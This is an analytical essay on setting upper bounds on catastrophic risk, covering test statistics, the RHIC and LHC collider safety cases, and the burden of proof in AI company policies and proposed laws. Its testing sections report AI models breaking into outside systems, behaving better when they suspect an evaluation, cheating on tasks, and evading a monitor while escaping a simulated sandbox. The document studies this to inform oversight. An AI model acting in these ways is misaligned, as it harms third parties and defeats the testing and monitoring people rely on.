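The argument against the halt also fails. To succeed, it would have to show that the halt is worse than licensing even when each term is set at the end of its range that most favors the halt. At those values, an AI risk of 8% and no policy-caused risk, the halt is 150 units better. These bounds cannot decide between the two policies, so the officials need either better evidence or another way to choose.

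If two opposing bounding arguments use the same ranges and the same measure of what matters, at most one can succeed. When both seem to work, somebody has left out a term or compared the policy with the wrong alternative. For example, Bengio has remarked that even a 1% chance of extinction is unacceptable, while Bostrom gives a limit of 97%. Using the 1% to justify a prohibition requires an upper bound on the losses and harm the prohibition could cause, and using the 97% to justify an immediate launch requires reasons not to wait and to count only people now alive.

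Less drastic policies can be easier to justify. If the AI risk is at least 4%, testing and reporting requirements that cut it by a tenth are better than doing nothing unless they create almost a 0.4% chance of an equally large catastrophe. An opponent would have to explain how requiring tests of AI models could create that much risk.

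## Showing that a risk is below a limit

An upper bound on the probability of catastrophe justifies a risky activity if the activity would still be worthwhile at that probability. Suppose releasing an AI model would bring 10 units of benefit, and a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. The release breaks even at a risk of 10 / 10,000, or 0.1%. To show that the risk is lower, a developer might use a record of tests, an argument about how the system works, or a long history of similar events in nature.

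### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system passes all n tests it is given. If the tests are independent and the system fails with probability p on each use, the chance of passing them all is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup> when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np is about 3, so a tester can claim with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n.

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence, because a system that failed once in 100 uses would pass all 300 tests only 4.9% of the time. A claim of "below one in a million" needs about three million tests without a failure. If one of n tests fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A developer who sees one failure in 300 tests can therefore claim only that the risk is below 1.6%, and needs about 475 tests in total, with no second failure, to lower the bound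 to 1%.

The 95% means that testers who use this method will pass at most 5% of the systems that are over the limit. It doesn't mean that 95% of the systems that pass are under the limit. If a laboratory built only systems that fail slightly more than once in 100 uses, every system that passed would be over the limit.

The bound also applies to a single use, while a decision to release a model concerns all its uses. A model that fails once in a million tasks will fail about ten times a day if it handles ten million tasks daily. To keep the chance of even one catastrophic failure below 0.1% over a billion uses, the developer would need a bound of one in a trillion per use, which would require about three trillion tests without a failure.

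### Why AI tests support weaker claims

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If a developer writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, and the model always behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 10% instead of 1%.

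Real failures do cluster like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. The search found four incidents, or one per 120 million transcripts. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the models might have had internet access found three of the four, or one per 47,000, a rate more than 2,500 times higher. Someone who had checked a million of the other transcripts would have found no incidents and learned almost nothing about the rate among transcripts where the models might have had internet access.

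A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use because it can tell them apart. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive system that can recognise tests could look harmless in them and act differently after release.

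Suppose such a model passes 300 tests but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only the other 12 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and passing 12 tests gives an upper bound of about 22%. The developer would need 7,500 tests to bring the bound back to 1%. This is a worst case, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless.

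There is some evidence that suspicion changes behaviour. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. If real use were always five times as risky as tests, 300 clean tests would support a bound of 5%. But the experiment used only one task, and peralice called the results very tentative.

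In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company published almost nothing about how that awareness changed the choices. Without knowing the direction and size of the effect, nobody can correct the bound for it.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when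 the model believed that nothing was real. Bad behaviour is therefore still evidence of danger when a model suspects a simulation, although good behaviour is then only weak evidence of safety.

The remaining assumption is that testers notice failures. AISI treats its own counts of cheating by models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches a share d of failures, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × d). 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December research, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor, which had access only to the model's actions, therefore caught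 at most 55% of attempts. With such a monitor, 300 runs without an alarm support an upper bound no lower than 1.8%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Nobody can test 300 times whether an AI system will cause a catastrophe, so an upper bound on the risk must rest at least partly on argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a risk assessment gives the probability of disaster only if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is then:

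P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report gives a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the reader should put the total at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The same doubts would hardly change an estimate of 10%.

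The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never need retracting. Serious errors also occur when experts know that lives are at stake. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

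Doubt about a very low risk estimate counts mainly against safety, even though the true risk could be lower as well as higher. If a report puts a risk at one in a billion, the true value can be lower by at most one in a billion, and nearly any other value would raise the average.

The hardest term to estimate is the chance of disaster if the argument fails. In 2011, Peter Bishop and colleagues, who study the reliability of safety-critical software, worked out what follows if nothing is known about it. Suppose an assessor is 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is below y. In the worst case, it is exactly y if the assessor is right, and failure is certain if the assessor is wrong. The expected probability of failure is then:

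(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

With 95% confidence that the probability is below one in a million, x is 5%, y is 0.0001%, and the result is about 5%, almost all of it from x. Loosening the limit to one in 100 would raise the result only to 5.95%, whereas cutting the doubt, x, to 0.1% instead would lower it to about 0.1%. A developer who wants to defend a very small limit therefore has to be almost certain of the argument behind it.

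Tests can help a great deal, because a system that always fails could not have passed them. Suppose the assessor with 5% doubt then sees 300 clean tests that do resemble real use. The worst remaining case is a failure probability of about 1 in 300, which is high enough to matter but would still produce a clean record 37% of the time. In that case, the doubt falls from 5% to about 1.9%, and the chance of failure on the next use is about 1.9% of 1 in 300, or roughly 1 in 16,000. By themselves, the tests would have supported only a bound of 1%, and the argument only a bound of about 5%.

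### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at very high energy. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and eventually consume the planet. Others worried that a collision might cause empty space to shift into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

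Physicists thought both outcomes extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. They also had evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei travelling close to the speed of light, have been colliding with one another and with matter for billions of years. The laboratory's safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, cites an estimate that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would add 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives an upper limit of 2 in 10<sup>36</sup> on the risk to empty space.

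For strangelets, the review relied on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it and has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray impacts. But Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noted that these impacts might differ from the experiment. A cosmic ray hits the Moon so fast that any strangelet it made would keep moving and probably break up in further collisions. RHIC's beams collide head-on, so they could leave a strangelet almost at rest.

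They looked instead at head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space, which would leave slow strangelets in the gas that forms stars:

1. Let p be the chance that one collision makes a dangerous strangelet. By their calculation, a star like the Sun would contain 10<sup>16</sup> × p strangelets on average.
2. A galaxy has about 25 billion stars, and the strangelets have had about 10 billion years to build up. Strangelets would therefore destroy about 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × p stars a year.
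3. Each destruction would look like a supernova. A galaxy has at most about five supernovae every thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again, or 2.5 per thousand years.
4. So p must be below 10<sup>−19</sup>. With 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 in a billion per year.

Dar and colleagues wrongly concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At the upper bound, RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet on average in that time, which gives a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

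The physicist Adrian Kent made this criticism and a more basic one. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the published bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The table gives the results for ten years of running, using the safety review's revised figures.

| Evidence and assumptions | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at that bound |
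|---|---|---|
| Supernovae, Earth destroyed quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Supernovae, Earth destroyed slowly | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argued that a risk of killing everyone is at least as bad if the expected number of deaths is the same. UK rules on radioactive waste allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. For an accident that would kill everyone, the same standard allows a risk of about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year, roughly two million times lower than the supernova bound. When Kent also counted future generations, his limit fell to 10<sup>−22</sup>.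 Multiplying the probability by the world's population gives the expected loss, which is needed to judge whether a bound is low enough, though Alvaro De Rújula, one of the physicists who had calculated the supernova bound, called this multiplication "absurd".

The first version of the safety review said that a Moon bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticized it, the revised version dropped the phrase, tightened the calculations tenfold, and stated that it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had partly relied on the original version when it approved the experiment, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

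The Moon bounds also fall short of the 95% confidence that the 3/n rule gives. Kent explained in a 2015 note that they are set at the risk at which cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet on average during the Moon's lifetime. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. For 95% confidence, the bounds would have to be three times as large.

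None of this shows that RHIC was dangerous. Kent stressed that the figures are bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. Jaffe and colleagues had rested their case mainly on theory. They accepted that contrived assumptions about strangelets, such as that they decay before reaching a star, could invalidate the cosmic-ray bounds, but added that these assumptions would not make RHIC any more likely to produce a dangerous strangelet. This defence is reasonable, but it means that only people who already trust the theory can take reassurance from the numbers.

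Ord and colleagues used the case to show that the chance that an argument is wrong can exceed the risk it is used to bound. The supernova calculation takes around 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, over a million times the annual bound. The argument did contain an error, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only ever observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival so far cannot by itself show that such disasters are rare. Their corrected bound was one in a trillion per year.

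The main fear about the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it would make a black hole. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that it was safe. Black holes that small should evaporate at once. If they did not, those made by cosmic rays should carry an electric charge, so they would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If one argument is wrong, the others still limit the danger.

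Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that Mangano mentioned one below 10<sup>−40</sup> in a talk. No argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. Ord and colleagues calculated that, to keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The chance may well be that low, since a gap in a proof of safety is not a reason to expect a disaster, but someone has to make that case.

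### Numerical upper bounds for AI systems

That case is harder to make for AI, because models have already attacked real systems, whereas nobody has seen a strangelet. Researchers have still begun adapting methods from nuclear reactor engineering, which trace how small failures could combine into an accident and assign each failure a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading proposals. One describes scenarios, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack, and estimates how likely and how harmful each would be. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it, and updates the result as test data and incident reports arrive.

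Turning a risk estimate into an upper bound requires a complete list of the ways things could go wrong. Suppose analysts find three routes to a catastrophe and show that each has a probability of at most 0.1%. The total for those routes is then at most 0.3%, whether or not they overlap. But if the analysts missed a fourth route with a probability of 1%, the bound is wrong. Jackson and colleagues note that reactor methods work because engineers can list most failures in advance, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI system. They also find no consensus on the best method, although the European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for "state of the art" risk modelling.

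Another approach is to bound what a model can do, since a system that lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever it tries. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR reported that it could not set an upper bound from these tasks alone. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that conclusion partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

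Anthropic assesses the risk of its models before deciding on releases, and it mostly expresses its bounds in words. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on several claims, including that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. The second claim is the completeness assumption that the numerical methods also need. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In September 2026, the company's *System Card* (2026) for two newer models raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because the break-ins during testing made the company less certain. Neither phrase can be compared with a break-even probability without a number attached.

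Doubt about the argument is also likely to be large. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that developers under time pressure increasingly use AI to write safety documents, so a coherent document no longer shows that anyone understands the system. If there is a 5% chance that such a document is wrong, the worst-case formula cannot give a bound below about 5%, however small the risk stated in the document.

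Developers could reduce that doubt as the physicists at CERN did, by combining arguments. One argument might show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and another that monitors would catch any attempt to use it. If each has an independent 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. But a model that could recognise tests, hide its abilities and evade monitors would defeat both arguments at once. If there is a 2% chance that a model can do all three, the risk in the worst case is at least 2%, and more tests that the model can recognise will not lower that risk. AISI's researchers report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that models are becoming harder to monitor, in some respects faster than expected.

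## How companies and governments decide on bounds

When the evidence doesn't settle whether a risk is above or below a limit, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a release is worthwhile only if its risk is below 0.1%, and the evidence leaves open anything from 0.01% to 2%. The model stays unreleased if the developer must show that the risk is below the limit, but the developer can release it if a regulator must show that the risk is above the limit. The burden of proof would make no difference if the range were 0.01% to 0.05%, or 0.5% to 2%, because the whole range would be on one side of the limit.

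AI companies ran into this problem in 2025, when they could no longer show that their models were unable to help a novice make a biological weapon.

### Safeguards against an unconfirmed danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which was stricter than the protections it had used for any earlier model. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force allowed ordinary protections only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds, including one for helping novices make weapons capable of mass killing.

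Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 crossed that threshold. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for those protections. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that Anthropic was not claiming to know the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

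Anthropic added filters that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of information about weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a file as large as the model would take long enough for staff to notice. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

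OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI rated the product "High" for biological and chemical risk, the rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could do this.

The test results were mixed. The biosecurity group SecureBio gave ChatGPT Agent ten very hard biology questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier model. On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. Experts who tried it for several hours thought inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills, and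 that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced users back by months.

OpenAI was cautious because its previous models were already close to the threshold and several small improvements could together carry a model across it. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never find an important change, even if ten releases together had made a large difference. OpenAI also described its test results as lower bounds on what the model could do, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. A poor score therefore could not prove that the model was safe.

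OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards, such as refusing requests that might help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious ones for expert review. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who thought releasing the model without them would have been "deeply irresponsible." OpenAI later gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same rating for the same reason. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, recommended this approach to other developers in *Risky Business*.

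Each company had test results that put its model near a threshold, so neither was arguing from mere possibility. Anthropic also ruled out the need for protections stricter than ASL-3. Both treated uncertainty as a reason for caution only where they had some evidence of risk.

This rule makes sense when safeguards are cheap. Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards cost $50 million and halve the risk of an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. They break even at a risk of 0.1%. Withholding the model might cost $5 billion and remove the rest of the risk. That would be worth the extra cost only if the original risk were above about 10%. On these figures, a company that cannot rule out a 1% risk should therefore add the safeguards but has no reason to withhold the model.

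### What companies promise now

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. To keep that commitment, the company had to know when a model had reached that level.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

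Later that month, Anthropic replaced the policy. The July 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that every developer of sufficiently capable models make a "strong argument" that they are safe, which would require establishing an upper bound on the danger. But Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard on its own. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Anthropic does promise to delay development if necessary when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

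Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on. An earlier clause had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, called this a relaxation of commitments.

The upper bound Anthropic recommends is also vague. For biological weapons, Anthropic says a developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack by such a group is 1 in 1,000 a year, and an attack would kill ten million people. A model that raises the chance by 10% adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. One reviewer might call that increase insignificant, while another would reject any product expected to kill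 1,000 people a year.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards, using tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, along with evidence of how well the safeguards work. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the overall risk. Anthropic says on its website that the reports "quantify risk", but its policy does not require a probability or define "low".

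Changes such as Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" in September 2026 are hard to interpret without a number. Suppose one reader takes those words to mean 0.005% and 0.05%, and another takes them to mean 0.5% and 1%. If 0.1% is the highest risk at which the release is worthwhile, the first reader should support it under both ratings and the second should oppose it under both, even if they both trust Anthropic's judgment completely.

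OpenAI's standard is no more precise. Its ChatGPT Agent system card describes a commitment to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not state what probability of harm would be low enough.

Anthropic's policy also allows an argument from marginal risk, meaning the risk that its own models add to what other companies' models already impose. Suppose five companies together create a 5% risk of catastrophe. If one stopped, its rivals would take over most of its work, and the total would fall only to 4.8%. Each company could truthfully say that stopping alone would cut the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, and all five might continue on that basis, even though stopping together would remove the whole 5%. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect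 the company's public mission, must approve any Risk Report in which the marginal argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in two essays in autumn 2026. In the November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that the risks depend on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make them "very small". He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster".

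Policies can change the risk, so no single number describes it. People need probabilities for each choice open to them and for what others will do. Suppose the risk is 10% if companies race and 1% if they take every reasonable precaution. An official who thinks the two equally likely would put the overall risk at 5.5%. The 1% figure supports going ahead only if companies will take those precautions.

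Amodei gave no figure for "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted the claim more than argued for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is shorter than that, so Lifland (2026) concluded in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that success probably requires an international agreement.

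The September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two main reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei worried that more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. The table shows what kind of claim supports each main step in the two essays.

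| Step or claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| AI agents could take over the internet in 6–12 months | An estimate of timing, with no probability |
| An extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk | An estimate of risk reduction, with no number |
| The right choices can make the risks very small | An upper bound that depends on those choices, with no number |
| Outside evaluators should work inside AI companies | Neither an estimate nor a bound; they would help to establish both |
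| Companies should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones | Neither; the period is a starting point that an agency could lengthen |
| Government should block models that pose an unacceptable risk | A lower bound on the risk, which the government would have to establish |

The case for evaluators depends least on agreement about how dangerous AI is, because someone who thinks the risk is tiny might want evaluators to confirm that, and someone who thinks it is large might want them to find the problems.

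The case for a slowdown depends mostly on what people would do with the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling advanced AI, whereas researchers can learn from current models both what works and what goes wrong. Someone could therefore have opposed a pause in 2023 and support one now without changing their estimate of the risk, because they now expect a pause to remove more of it.

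Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and partly because he believes people can build AI safely. Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but Amodei did not give a probability at which it would stop.

### How much time a six-week delay gains

Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported him saying that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

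That comparison measures how much the delay hurts Anthropic, but not how much longer it gives the world to prepare. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue during it. Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

Whether postponing a training run is justified can depend on how long it delays dangerous capabilities. Suppose a year's delay in those capabilities would remove 20% of the risk, shorter delays would remove proportionally less, and a catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as postponing the training. If the capabilities arrived six weeks later, about 2.3% of the risk would be removed, and postponing would be worthwhile if the risk were above 0.43%. If they arrived only three days later, about 0.16% would be removed, and the risk would have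 to be above 6.1%. Someone who is sure only that the risk is at least 1% could therefore justify postponing the training in the first case but not in the second.

The delay may still be worthwhile, since gaining time was not Anthropic's only aim. If better security and alignment removed a further 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.9%. The forecast of two to three days does not include that benefit. Judging the delay would require evidence of what Anthropic's staff achieved during the six weeks.

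Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimated that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept doing it throughout the period of rapid progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the whole industry would postpone it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each generation of models arrives later than it otherwise would. But it is still only about a third of a year, since researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good. In his essay, Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two".

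These forecasts all come from one model with very uncertain inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejected the proposals without needing a forecast. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and argued that the driver should stop because slowing to 85 km/h would not help much. This is a bounding argument because it applies wherever the edge might be. But it assumes that stopping is safe and that the other drivers will stop too, which Amodei denies.

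### Who has to prove what in law

Several proposed laws would take these decisions away from companies, but they differ in who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply without anyone having to prove that a particular system was dangerous. Developers also could not avoid the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence by establishing an upper bound on the risk.

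Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for people who get around the safeguards. For example, if past tests have understated the risk by up to a factor of five, a developer with a limit of 0.1% should go ahead only if the measured risk is at most 0.02%. The code does not set the size of the margin, and each developer writes its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

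Choosing a margin is easier than showing that a model stays within it. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the point where larger ones might become dangerous. In 2024 the company admitted that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating AI like aircraft and wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of models that "do not meet high standards of safety". Under that wording, a developer who cannot show that a model meets the standard should not be allowed to release it. But Anthropic's legislative framework, published with the essay under the same title, would let the government block models that "pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm". If officials must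 first show that a model poses such a risk, a developer could be allowed to release an untested model.

The framework would reduce that danger by requiring developers to produce evidence. According to The Decoder, it would cover companies that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. OpenAI had made its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, even with strong evidence of danger.

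A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress put a much heavier burden on the government. The Next Web reported in October 2026, after Politico published the draft, that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The table applies three possible rules to three invented models and uses 0.1% as the highest acceptable risk.

| Risk that the evidence leaves open | Developer must show it is below 0.1% | Regulator must show it is above 0.1% | Government must show an imminent catastrophe |
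|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.05% | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.01% to 2% | Block | Release | Release |
| 0.5% to 2% | Block | Block | Release |

The draft's requirement that a threat be imminent would be hard to meet even in the last row. Everyone there agrees that the model's risk is at least five times the limit, but a court would be unlikely to call a 2% chance of catastrophe imminent. The requirement also excludes slow dangers. A model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe ten years later could be far too dangerous to release without posing any imminent threat.

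Amodei's November essay proposed a lower standard of proof. The government could block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk", during training or before release, after a well-defined administrative process. Amodei also proposed blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as Ortutay reported. Under that rule, once a model crossed a threshold, its developer would have to show that the safeguards had kept up, and officials would not need to show how likely a catastrophe was.

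Amodei also wants existing liability law to stay in force, so that companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful before a regulator has proved anything. But it works poorly for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Should developers bear the burden?

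Developers know more about their models than anyone else and can run the tests that would resolve uncertainty about the risks. They have a reason to run those tests if a policy restricts models whose risks are uncertain, but they may do better by not testing if the policy allows such models. Drug companies, for example, pay for large clinical trials largely because they cannot sell a new drug without them.

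Companies also have money at stake in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that even outside evaluators could resist financial pressure if they depended on the companies they assess. He predicted that an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk would eventually apply for a job there. Amodei had compared evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors have government authority. Lifland likewise thought that giving government the power to block models would cause many huge problems but would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks for the public.

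The main objection is that developers may be unable to meet the burden of proof however safe their models are. Even a clean test record cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, and the chance that the safety argument is wrong can by itself exceed the risk limit. A strict rule could then act as a ban that no legislature voted for. It could also push development to countries without such a rule.

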